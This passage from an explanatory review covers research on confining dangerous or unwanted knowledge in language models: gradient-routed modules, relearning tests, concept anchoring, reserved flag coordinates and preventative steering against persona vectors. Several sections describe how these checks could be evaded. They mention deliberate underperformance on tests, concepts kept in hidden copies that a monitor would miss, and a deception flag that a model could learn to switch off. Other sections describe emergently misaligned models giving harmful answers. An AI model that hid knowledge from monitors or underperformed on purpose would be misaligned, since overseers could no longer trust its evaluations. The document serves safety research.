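For text labelled as virology, the core and the virology module both take part in the forward pass. Training updates the module on all of that text but updates the core on only some of it. In the 800-million-parameter experiments, it updated the core weights, which include the attention heads, on half of the virology batches. On a set of children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied the share of labelled text used to update the core from none to all. As the share rose, the model improved on ordinary stories and on a topic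 whose module was on, but isolation weakened because it also improved on topics whose modules were off.

The core always trains on ordinary text, and the program sometimes switches on one random module and trains it too. Without this step, a module never sees ordinary text during training, so its output disturbs the core when an operator leaves it on. In the story experiment, a model trained without random activation did nearly as well on ordinary stories, with all modules off, as a model trained normally for 98% as long. With one module on, the figure fell to 87%. With random activation at a moderate rate, both figures were about 93%. When a random module was on for every ordinary batch, the core came to depend on the modules, and switching them all off reduced the figure to 79%.

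### What the compute ratio measures

These percentages are compute ratios, which compare a model's loss with the learning curve of an ordinary model trained on all the data:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{steps the ordinary model needed to reach this loss}}{\text{steps in its whole training run}}$$

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps, and its virology loss is 3.0 after 12,000 steps and 2.8 at the end. If a GRAM model has a virology loss of 3.0 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.6. Roland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the ordinary model's losses and extend it past the end of training, so a model with a loss below 2.8 gets a ratio above 1. The ratio makes topics comparable, since the same drop in loss can take little compute early in training and much more later.

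A model that has never read about virology can still predict much of a virology text from grammar and general knowledge, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the virology knowledge remains. The useful comparison is with a model trained on filtered data, not with zero.

### How closely one model imitates five

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories and gave four of the 48 topics their own modules. They compared it with five models trained separately on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. They also compared it with two other methods. LoRA, which takes less compute, trains a filtered model and then adds small trainable matrices for each topic while the original weights stay fixed. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted text as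 uncertain as possible.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's figures are within about 0.02 of the filtered models' throughout. LoRA removed more but was clearly worse at ordinary stories, and a short retraining restored almost everything MaxEnt had removed. One prompt described a boy who wakes to a whirring sound outside the house. The GRAM model continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots in the fields when it was off. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of topics with modules to 20, the gap between kept and removed topics narrowed a little but remained clear.

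The next experiment dealt with knowledge that could be misused. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each from virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The general scientific papers had the same format as the specialized ones, so a module could not lower the loss just by learning their format.

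GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models on ordinary text, kept topics and removed topics. It needed one training run, with the same compute as the ordinary model, while the filtered models needed five. LoRA did about as well here, so the main result doesn't show that routing is necessary. Roland and colleagues suspect that the small amount of specialist text favoured LoRA.

Each of four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues' main comparison covered five of them, with at most one module on. They also tested the model with all four on, a combination that never occurred in training, and it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. When they combined LoRA's four add-ons, it got worse on every topic. They could also turn a module up gradually by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As they did, the model steadily improved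 on the module's topic, while its performance on ordinary text hardly changed.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training data with the model and kept the four special topics at 1% of the ordinary data. They compared GRAM and LoRA with one filtered model trained on the virology papers but none of the other three topics. Both methods performed similarly to it at every size. For both filtering and GRAM, the compute ratio on the removed topics fell as models grew. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general language from specialist text, whereas a large one learns more that is specific to the topic, so a large model falls further behind without that text.

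This is a relative measure. The larger models are still better at the removed topics in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog. A 5-billion-parameter model without the virology papers may do better on virology than a 50-million-parameter model trained on them, so a widening gap doesn't mean the remaining knowledge is becoming safer.

The result at 5 billion parameters also calls for caution, because each method was run only once at the two largest sizes and GRAM's score on virology, the topic it kept, rose above the trend. Large training batches have to be processed in pieces, and the smaller runs added up gradients from pieces meant for different parts of the network. Gradients from ordinary text therefore diluted the updates to the modules. The largest run avoided this. In a check at 200 million parameters, keeping the gradients apart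 raised the compute ratio on kept topics from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removal unchanged. Most of the published runs may therefore understate how well GRAM can learn the topics it keeps.

To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 500,000 tokens from each removed topic, repeating the tokens up to 200 times, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. Resistance also appeared to grow with model size. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that getting around the removal becomes relatively harder and more expensive as models get larger.

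The design of the test accounts for at least part of that trend. The sample was the same size for every model, while the amount of specialist text in training grew with model size. The sample's 500,000 tokens equaled about 20% of the original text on a topic for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The test shows that a fixed, small amount of data restores less in a large model, but not how much data or compute an attacker would need to restore the rest. Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

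### What an overseer gains

With either method, the developer knows in advance where labelled knowledge is supposed to be and can test whether switching that part off removes the ability. GRAM lets an operator leave the virology module on for a vetted laboratory, switch it off for everyone else, and delete its weights before publishing the model. This is good evidence that the ability can be suppressed at run time, and the relearning tests are reasonable evidence that it can be removed at this scale.

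Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues measured whether an overseer can read a module's activity. They didn't fit a probe to the reserved neurons, report an AUROC, or test whether stronger activity in a module meant that the model was using the module's topic. Shilov and colleagues came closest by measuring gradients, which show which weights training on a text would change, not which knowledge the model uses when it answers.

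The blog post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* proposes using the known location of dangerous knowledge to monitor when a model uses it. An overseer could partly switch off a module and watch how the output changes. For instance, a module might hold knowledge of how developers test AI systems. If the model did better on a test with that module off, it might have been underperforming deliberately. The post cites the steering experiment in which Cloud and colleagues tied California to one coordinate. That experiment supports the idea that partial ablation can reveal an influence on the output, but nobody has shown that it detects deliberate underperformance.

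GRAM's design also makes it doubtful that a monitor could detect virology from the module's activity alone. A module produces some output for any text when it is on, and the random activation trains it to process ordinary text. The core also learns from some of the virology papers, so a monitor that watched only the module would miss the use of that knowledge. A probe on the module might still be more reliable than one on the whole residual stream, and this would be simple to test on these models.

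### Knowledge that a model can work out again

Removing facts may do little if the model can infer them from what remains. A method that imitates filtering the training data can't remove facts that a model trained on the filtered data would still infer. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own subset of 100 neurons per layer from a pool of 8,000. To remove an article, they switched its neurons off. They also retrained the model without certain articles and tested it on facts that appeared only in those articles. The retrained model still ranked some of the correct answers above plausible wrong ones, and switching off the articles' neurons in the original model gave much the same result.

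A user can also supply the missing material in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering, and they present it as one layer of defence among several. In a LessWrong discussion of the GRAM paper by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still be useful once models could keep learning or work out what they lacked. Another participant replied that the same question applies to filtering, that a company running a closed model can watch for virology texts in the prompt, and that reading millions of tokens before every answer takes compute.

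This is a fair answer for a closed model, although removal then depends on a working prompt monitor. It is much weaker for a model with public weights, because nobody can check what users give it. It also covers only knowledge supplied in the prompt. If a model could derive the dangerous step from general biology, the prompt would contain nothing unusual to flag.

### Topics that overlap

Anthropic calls entanglement the deeper open problem, since some dangerous abilities may overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing biology with SGTM also set back medicine, chemistry and environmental science by the equivalent of 38% of training compute. Filtering has the same problem, but the weak filter's penalty was only 7%, so unavoidable overlap doesn't explain all of SGTM's extra damage.

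Roland and colleagues chose topics with fairly clear boundaries and measured ordinary ability as one average over all the ordinary data. Medicine is a small part of that data, so the average could hide a substantial drop in medical ability. In a few example sentences, turning off the virology module raised the model's loss mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral", and didn't affect grammar. But they picked those sentences as illustrations, and some of the affected words, such as "expression", are ordinary vocabulary in genetics.

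Ghosal and colleagues raise a related objection, that routing allows only a few broad categories and prevents the model from learning across them. In their own model, the shared neurons learn from every article, and general performance matched a standard model's. The objection applies less to GRAM than to strict masking, because GRAM's core also learns from some of the specialist text. But six million GRAM modules would be impractical, so a developer who has to remove single documents needs a method closer to Ghosal and colleagues'.

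### Labels, and the case for filtering

Both methods need someone to decide what counts as dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A developer who filters with it would lose over 8% of the training data. With routing, the model still learns from wrongly flagged text, though it loses what it learned there if the developer later switches the module off.

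To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues hid half of them at random in a 400-million-parameter model and trained every module on the unlabelled text. With its modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the special topics, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on ordinary text was 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering. This is the clearest advantage of routing over filtering in either paper, but a real classifier is more likely to miss whole kinds of text than random examples. It might miss virology written as fiction or in a rare language, where absorption is least certain to work. Roland and colleagues leave such errors as an open question.

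Filtering, however, needs no new architecture and leaves more compute for ordinary text. It has also been tested on a more direct measure of danger. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while useful abilities survived. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text. The case for routing is therefore strongest when a developer has poor labels or wants to offer the same model with and without the knowledge.

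### Use outside research

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure that it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that adding it to a production system would take significant effort and bring complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. They also don't know what happens to the modules when developers later train the model to follow instructions or please human raters. That training could strengthen the separation or erode it, for example by adding some of the virology module's knowledge to the core. Ward and colleagues showed that routing can begin during this later stage, with new neurons added to a finished model, but they did not test whether modules from the first stage survive it.

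## Training a model to write a concept in a reserved place

A developer can choose a place in activation space for a concept before training, and add a loss term that grows when the activations for labelled examples fall elsewhere. An overseer would then know from the start which activations to read. Masks and modules, by contrast, determine which weights learn from labelled text but not what form the resulting activations take.

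Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, train small networks to reproduce colours and pull their representations of red examples towards a fixed direction. Ye and Cui train a language model to use 16 coordinates of its residual stream as flags for five everyday concepts. Both losses control what the network writes in the reserved place, but a network could satisfy either one perfectly and still keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere, where a monitor of the reserved place would miss it.

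### Loss terms that set a position

Fraser and Wielopolski's networks are autoencoders whose input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and whose code has four or five numbers. Before the decoder rebuilds the colour, the network normalizes the code $z$ by dividing it by its own length:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

For example, (3, 4, 0, 0) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Every code then lies on a sphere of radius 1, so codes differ only in direction. Multiplying two codes number by number and adding the results gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the codes point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

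The whole loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\Omega_{\text{sep}} + \sum_k \ell_k\,\lambda_k\,\Omega_k$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the squared error of the rebuilt colour, $\Omega_{\text{sep}}$ keeps codes apart, and each $\Omega_k$ attracts codes to a chosen place or repels them from it. The weights $\lambda$ set the strength of each term, and $\ell_k$ is 1 for the examples to which term $k$ applies and 0 for the rest. In the table, $v$ is a chosen direction of length 1 and $D$ is a chosen set of coordinates.

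| Term | Formula | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of $(\hat{z}_i \cdot \hat{z}_j)^{100}$ over pairs in a batch | all examples | stops codes from bunching together |
| Anchor | $1 - \hat{z} \cdot v$ | labelled examples | pulls codes towards $v$ |
| Subspace | sum of $\hat{z}_i^2$ over coordinates outside $D$ | labelled examples | pulls codes into $D$ |
| Anti-anchor | $\max(0, \hat{z} \cdot v)$ | all examples | pushes away codes within 90° of $v$ |
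| Anti-subspace | sum of $\hat{z}_i^2$ over coordinates in $D$ | all examples | pushes codes out of $D$ |

Suppose the direction for red is (1, 0, 0, 0). The code (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) then has an anchor loss of 0.4 and an anti-subspace loss of 0.36 on the first coordinate. Because the separation term has a high exponent, it mostly affects close neighbours. A pair of codes with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes about 0.00003. The subspace term is for concepts that no single direction can capture, such as hue, which runs in a circle.

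For a red example, the anchor term and the anti-subspace term pull in opposite directions. Fraser and Wielopolski handle this by changing the weights on the two terms during the 1,500 training steps. The anti-subspace term is strong at first and clears the coordinate of every colour. The anchor term becomes dominant at around step 200 and pulls red into the cleared space, and at step 750 the anti-subspace weight falls almost to zero. They found no fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments, so they tuned the schedules by hand while watching how the codes moved. This was practical because each code had four numbers and could be plotted.

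### Eighty-three labels for red

The labels were deliberately sparse and noisy. Each time the training program drew a colour, it labelled that colour "red" with probability

$$p = 0.08\,\left[r\left(1 - \tfrac{g}{2} - \tfrac{b}{2}\right)\right]^8$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red gets a label 8% of the time and orange, at (1, 0.5, 0), 0.8% of the time. Out of 96,064 training examples, an average of 83 had the label, or about 0.09%. The examples came from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times. By the formula, only about 15 of the labels fell on pure red, and most of the others went to its neighbours.

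For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders from different random starting weights. When red was anchored to the first coordinate, the codes took up the intended arrangement in all 60 runs. They then tried two ways of removing red. Suppression projects red's direction out of the code while the network runs. Ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate. The table shows how much the average squared error rose from 0.00 in the best run of each design.

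| Colour | Suppression, anchor only | Ablation, anchor only | Suppression, axis cleared | Ablation, axis cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the anchor alone, suppression affected red and spared the other colours in the table, but ablation damaged cyan as badly as red. Cyan is red's opposite, and the network had placed it at the other end of the same axis, where the first coordinate is close to −1, so zeroing that coordinate affects both colours. A full projection would also affect both, but the formula in the paper's appendix sets a code's alignment with red to zero if the code lies on the far side, which would explain why suppression did not affect cyan.

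In the second design, Fraser and Wielopolski used a code of five numbers and added two terms, an anti-subspace term for the first coordinate and an anti-anchor term for the direction opposite red. Nothing else then depended on that coordinate, and ablating it removed red without measurable harm to cyan.

They also predicted the size of the errors for red. If the decoder gets no useful signal and falls back on mid-grey, every channel of red is off by 0.5, so the average squared error is 1/4. After ablation, they expected a random colour, which gives an average of 1/3. The measured errors, 0.284 and 0.343, are close to these predictions but don't confirm the explanations behind them. The suppressed network turned red into a dark grey rather than a mid-grey, and a decoder that always output black would also have an error of exactly 1/3 on red.

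Ablation was less dependable than suppression. The researchers scored an intervention's selectivity by how much of the variation in error a colour's similarity to red explained. Across the 60 runs, suppression averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and ablation averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

The method also worked for a concept with more than one dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two coordinates, where the hues formed a circle, and then ablated both. The error rose by between 0.16 and 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, and stayed at 0.00 for black, grey and white.

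In this network, normalization makes a second copy of red unlikely. A code of length 1 that points exactly along the first axis has zeros in all its other coordinates, so they cannot hold a copy. But a code with a cosine of 0.99 with that axis still has a length of 0.14 in the other coordinates, and Fraser and Wielopolski judged removal by the original decoder's error. Cloud and colleagues tested their digit autoencoder more strictly by training a new decoder on one half of the code. Fraser and Wielopolski also warn that ablation may leave traces that help someone recover the concept. For instance, ablating red would leave an unusually short code before normalization, which could reveal what kind of input the developer had removed.

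### Predicting side effects from an angle

If a developer suppresses red, how much will orange suffer? Suppose the code for a colour makes an angle $\theta$ with red's direction $v$. Suppression changes the code by

$$\Delta\hat{z} = -(\hat{z} \cdot v)\,v = -\cos\theta\; v$$

which has length $|\cos\theta|$. If the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the rebuilt colour changes in proportion, and squaring the change gives the error:

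$$\text{error}(\theta) \approx \text{error}(0)\,\cos^2\theta$$

For fully vivid colours, Fraser and Wielopolski's similarity score falls evenly from 1 at red to 0 at 90° from red on the colour wheel, so orange, at 30°, scores 2/3. If the network has arranged its codes so that similarity equals the cosine, the predicted error for orange is 0.284 × (2/3)² = 0.126. Lime is 120° from red, so its predicted error is zero, and its measured error was 0.00. In the best run, the square of similarity accounted for 99% of the variation in error.

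This fit is impressive, but it tests the rule against colour similarity, not the measured angles. It therefore shows that the assumptions work well together in this network. It can't establish the exact power of the cosine, because the paper defines suppression in two ways. The main text subtracts the whole component along $v$, while the appendix multiplies that component by the alignment before subtracting it. The second version moves a code by $\cos^2\theta$, and the same derivation would give an error proportional to the fourth power of the cosine.

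Ablation follows a steeper rule. It zeroes the coordinate before normalization, which stretches what remains back to length 1. The squared distance that a code moves is then $2 - 2\sin\theta$. At 60°, where similarity is one half, this is 0.27, or 13% of its maximum, whereas the square rule would give 25%. The researchers found that errors rose with the cube of similarity, which would give 12.5%, and suggested that normalization was the reason. Ablating pure red leaves almost nothing to stretch, so its new direction depends on small leftovers from training, which probably accounts for much of the variation between runs.

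Fraser has since said that a developer could bound these side effects before intervening, and that no other method of its kind allows this. Only part of that claim follows from the geometry. Projecting out a direction changes an activation by exactly its component along that direction, but this is true of any direction in any network, including one found after training. Anchoring adds some assurance that the concept lies along the chosen direction and that little else does. The effect on the output depends on all the later computation that uses the activation. A colour decoder with one or two hidden layers may be close to linear, but a language model has dozens of layers in which a small change can grow.

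### Anchoring red in a transformer

Fraser's progress reports on the Manifund funding page *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring* cover the next stage. The model is a small transformer with a residual stream of 64 numbers, trained on equations such as "red + blue = purple". By around August 2026, Fraser had run six experiments to anchor red in it, fixing the method and hypotheses for each in advance.

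Fraser wanted labels that a developer could plausibly get for ordinary text, so each label covered a whole equation and did not identify the token that meant red. In the first experiment, red became readable along the direction Fraser had planned. But the experiment had no repulsive term, and the anchor pulled the whole range of colours along with red, so a monitor reading that direction would have had trouble telling red from other colours.

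Restoring the anti-subspace term reduced the drift. Applying the anchor only to the first colour in each equation worked better, but it isn't realistic for ordinary language, where nobody knows in advance which word carries the concept. Fraser therefore replaced it with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on whichever token is already closest to the anchor. When either colour in the equation could trigger the label, the pull concentrated on the red one in each case. Only the gentlest version of the soft minimum kept colours graded in every run, with reddish colours partly aligned and the others nearly perpendicular.

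Several hypotheses failed. Fraser had inherited the schedules from the autoencoder work and tested which of them the transformer needed. The anchor's schedule was unnecessary, as was half of the training. The repulsive term did need its schedule, because the grading disappeared when the term had a constant weight with the same total strength. The model lost little capability, mixing colours about as accurately as one without an anchor. Fraser also searched for the strength at which accuracy would begin to fall and reports that the main experiments were well below it.

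At that point, nobody had tried to suppress or ablate red in the transformer, so the results concern only reading the concept. Control may well be harder in a transformer than in the autoencoder, where everything the decoder receives passes through one short code. A later transformer layer can also get information from other tokens or other parts of the residual stream, and Fraser and Wielopolski list this bypass as an open problem. Ablation in the autoencoder was unreliable, but Fraser reports on Manifund that most of the trouble with variation between runs goes away if the developer chooses in advance what a deleted concept should turn into.

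Fraser trained a model, without any anchor, on colours written as names or as hexadecimal codes such as "#f00", never mixing the two in one equation. The model learned both notations well but represented them differently. Another version, trained on equations that mixed the notations, could combine a name with a code, but its representations also stayed separate. Labels that covered only the names might therefore anchor one representation of red and leave the other wherever training put it, as in the earlier example of poison requests written in prose and in code.

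Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research group Timaeus and recommended the project to a funder, worries that the project will move on to small language models too late. Fraser prefers to start with colours because a failure there would be due to the method, while a failure in a language model could have many other causes.

### Sixteen flags in a language model

Ye and Cui worked directly with a language model, Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 3,072 numbers in its residual stream. They reserved one to four neighbouring coordinates for each of five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming), 16 coordinates in total. Each coordinate should hold a fixed positive value when the model needs the corresponding concept for what it is writing, and zero otherwise.

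Other AI models wrote the training data, about 100 million tokens in 50,000 texts. Ye and Cui randomly assigned each text some of the five concepts and told the writing model to produce something that required knowledge of them. The assignment served as the label, so nobody had to label the finished texts. A text could get the label for dogs without containing the word "dog", for example if it asked about the world's most popular pet.

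Training has two stages, and both update all the model's weights:

1. For about 5,000 steps, the training program overwrites the 16 coordinates with the correct values at every layer. The model gets perfect flags for free and can learn to use them.
2. The program stops supplying the values and adds a position loss, which trains the model to write them itself.

The position loss is the average squared difference between the value in each reserved coordinate and its target:

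$$L_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{16K}\sum_{k,\,d}\,(h_{k,d} - y_{k,d})^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of layers, and the sum runs over every layer $k$ and each of the 16 reserved coordinates $d$. The model's value is $h_{k,d}$ and its target is $y_{k,d}$. Suppose the target for an active flag is 2 and the text is about dogs. A value of 1.5 in a dog coordinate contributes 0.25 before averaging, and so does a value of 0.5 in a cat coordinate, where the target is 0. The total loss is the usual prediction loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{pos}}$, where $\lambda$ rises during training.

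The position loss also keeps other information out of the reserved coordinates, because their target is zero whenever the concept is absent. Fraser and Wielopolski label so few examples that they need separate repulsive terms to do this.

After training, the right flags came on in Ye and Cui's examples from about the fifth layer onward. Earlier layers wrote them poorly, presumably because they had not yet computed what the text was about. The flags also came on while the model read the user's question, although the position loss covered only the model's own answers. This is thin evidence for a monitor, because Ye and Cui show only a few inputs and the falling loss, with no AUROC or false-alarm rate.

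### Overwriting the flags

To test whether the model used the flags, Ye and Cui overwrote them at every layer while it generated text. When they asked for a funny story and turned on the flags for animals and dogs, the model wrote about a mischievous dog. When they also turned on programming, it wrote about a dog who learns to code. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. When they asked for its favourite animal with animals off and food on, the model changed the subject to cooking.

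These examples are good evidence that the flags can influence the text, but Ye and Cui give only a few completions and no success rate, so we can't tell how often this works. They also don't compare the flags with a simple instruction in the prompt. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, such instructions did much better than steering with probe directions.

The test also closely resembles the first stage of training, in which the program overwrote the same coordinates at the same layers. Each label covered a whole text, so a flag could indicate at the first word that dogs would come up later, and a model that used this information would predict the text better. Ye and Cui write of their training, "We've done nothing but reward writing correct flags", but this describes only the second stage. The first stage rewarded the model for reading the flags, and they designed it to make the model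 depend on them.

### Does the model drop its spare copies?

More surprisingly, Ye and Cui argue that Phi-3-Mini stops representing the flagged concepts in the other 3,056 coordinates, because a model with limited space drops a duplicate once a concept is reliably available elsewhere. The model could already represent dogs and food before they changed anything, and they had expected that it might keep using those representations instead of the flags.

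To test this, they fitted linear probes to the activations at layer 10, averaged over the tokens of each answer. One set of probes read all 3,072 coordinates of the original model, and another read all the coordinates of the fine-tuned model except its 16 flags. Finance, which had no flag, served as a control.

| Concept | Drop in points | Accuracy in the original model | Accuracy after fine-tuning, flags left out |
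|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 18.1 | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Dogs | 10.3 | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Animals | 9.8 | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 9.4 | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 4.3 | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 10.4 | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (control) | 1.6 | 87.0% | 85.4% |

These probes were refitted, so their lower accuracy means that the concepts had become harder to read from the rest of the stream and had not just moved. But assuming that guessing would score 50%, the probes kept about two thirds of their advantage over guessing, and the programming probe was still 93.2% accurate. A developer who zeroed the 16 flags therefore could not assume that the concepts were gone. The measurements also cover only one layer, and copies of the concepts at other layers may have been affected differently.

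Fine-tuning on texts about these five concepts might also explain the drop, because it could have changed how the model represents them more than how it represents finance, with or without flags. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on the same texts without flags would show how much of the drop this explains. Another test would be to probe the fine-tuned model with its flags included. If those probes were more accurate than the original ones, that would support the idea that the information had moved into the flags.

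Even if the flags caused the drop, a shortage of space might not be the reason. Five concepts take up very little of a stream with 3,072 coordinates, especially if networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A simpler explanation may be that once later layers read the flags, losing the old copies no longer increases the prediction loss, so they fade as the weights change for other reasons. This resembles absorption in gradient routing. If a shortage of space is the reason, as Ye and Cui propose, erosion should be stronger in narrower models and when flags take up more of the stream. They tested only one model and probed it with 16 flags, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

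The paper reports how ordinary performance, measured by perplexity on Wikipedia text, changed with more flags. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 11 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

| Reserved coordinates | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.04 | – |
| 16 | 11.16 | 1% |
| 64 | 12.04 | 9% |
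| 128 | 12.22 | 11% |

Reserving 16 coordinates as flags reduces the model's capability very little. At about three coordinates per concept, 128 would be enough for roughly 40 concepts, but the drop in capability is then substantial, given that 128 coordinates are only 4% of the residual stream. Ye and Cui take the larger drop as a sign that every coordinate is valuable to the model. However, most of the increase comes between 16 and 64 coordinates, and doubling to 128 adds little, which is hard to reconcile with each coordinate contributing a similar amount. The drop is also measured against the original model, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning on synthetic text.

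### Concepts with no reason to hide

Red and dogs are convenient concepts to test because the training programs could label them easily and neither loss rewarded the network for keeping them out of the reserved place. Labeling alone would make deception harder to test, because a developer can label only the cases that someone recognizes.

The two methods differ in how they treat examples that contain the concept but have no label. Fraser and Wielopolski's anchor term ignores unlabelled examples, and their repulsive terms push every example away, but mostly early in training. Pure red was unlabelled in 92% of its appearances and still ended up at the anchor. Ye and Cui's position loss sets the target to zero for every unlabelled text. If a developer reserved a flag for deception and failed to label some deceptive texts, the loss would train the model to switch the flag off on those texts.

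## Adding or removing a concept direction during fine-tuning

A developer who has already found a direction for a concept can use it to control what a model learns, without assigning the concept a new location in the model. Two methods published in July 2025 do this. Preventative steering adds an unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning, while concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) projects it out.

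Much of the evidence concerns a side effect of fine-tuning called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In many tests of these methods, the insecure code stands in for the skill a developer wants to teach, and the broader harmful behaviour is the side effect to prevent.

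### Steering towards the unwanted trait

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in a paper on persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits. They focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up). To find the vector for evil, they have the model answer each question under two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), one telling it that it is an evil assistant and the other that it is a helpful one. A second model scores the answers for evil from 0 to 100, and they keep a pair only if the answer from the evil prompt scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. They then average the activations over each kept answer and take the difference of means at every layer.

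During fine-tuning, the training program adds this vector $v$ to the activation at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The vector stays fixed while the weights change.

Suppose that the model's activation along the trait direction is a single number $h$, which starts at 0, and that later layers predict the training data best when they receive 3. The loss is then

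$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + \alpha - 3)^2$$

and its gradient is $h + \alpha - 3$, so training moves $h$ until it equals $3 - \alpha$.

| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Loss before training | Value of $h$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 |

Without steering, the model learns $h = 3$ and acquires the trait. With $\alpha = 3$, the vector supplies all that is needed to fit the data, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing along this direction. With $\alpha = 5$, the vector supplies too much, so training lowers $h$ to −2. When the developer removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it had before fine-tuning.

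The first row shows what happens when a developer steers away from the trait. Training then has to offset the vector as well as fit the data, so the model ends up with more of the trait. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found this effect in two Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Steering away from a misalignment direction raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Random vectors of the same length did not raise it.

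### The disputed cost in capability

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of Chen, Arditi and colleagues' paper, describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data that gives models bad traits. One dataset contained only wrong answers to maths questions, yet models trained on it became evil and sycophantic and made things up. Preventative steering limited such changes with what Anthropic calls "little-to-no degradation" in capability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector from the finished model's activations as it ran reversed the changes but made the model less capable.

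The claim of "little-to-no degradation" in capability is too generous for the evil trait, as one reader pointed out using the team's own graph. At a steering strength of 1, the evil score fell from about 90 to about 50, while MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% to about 50%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model lost roughly a quarter of its advantage over guessing and was still often evil.

The same team got better results in a later experiment, in which they taught the Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 different questions and answers. They expected this to increase hallucination as a side effect, because the new facts were as absent from the model's earlier training as invented ones would be, so learning to state them could also make it more likely to state invented ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%.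 Preventative steering with the hallucination vector kept the hallucination score at its original level of about 20 out of 100, and the model still learned 79% of the facts. Subtracting the vector after training suppressed hallucination equally well but left accuracy on the new facts at 37%. MMLU accuracy did not fall at any strength of preventative steering they tried.

They also steered during fine-tuning on ordinary medical answers, which don't induce the traits. MMLU hardly changed, and the scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The one-number example predicts this fall, because steering with $\alpha = 2$ teaches $h = -2$ when the value that fits the data is 0.

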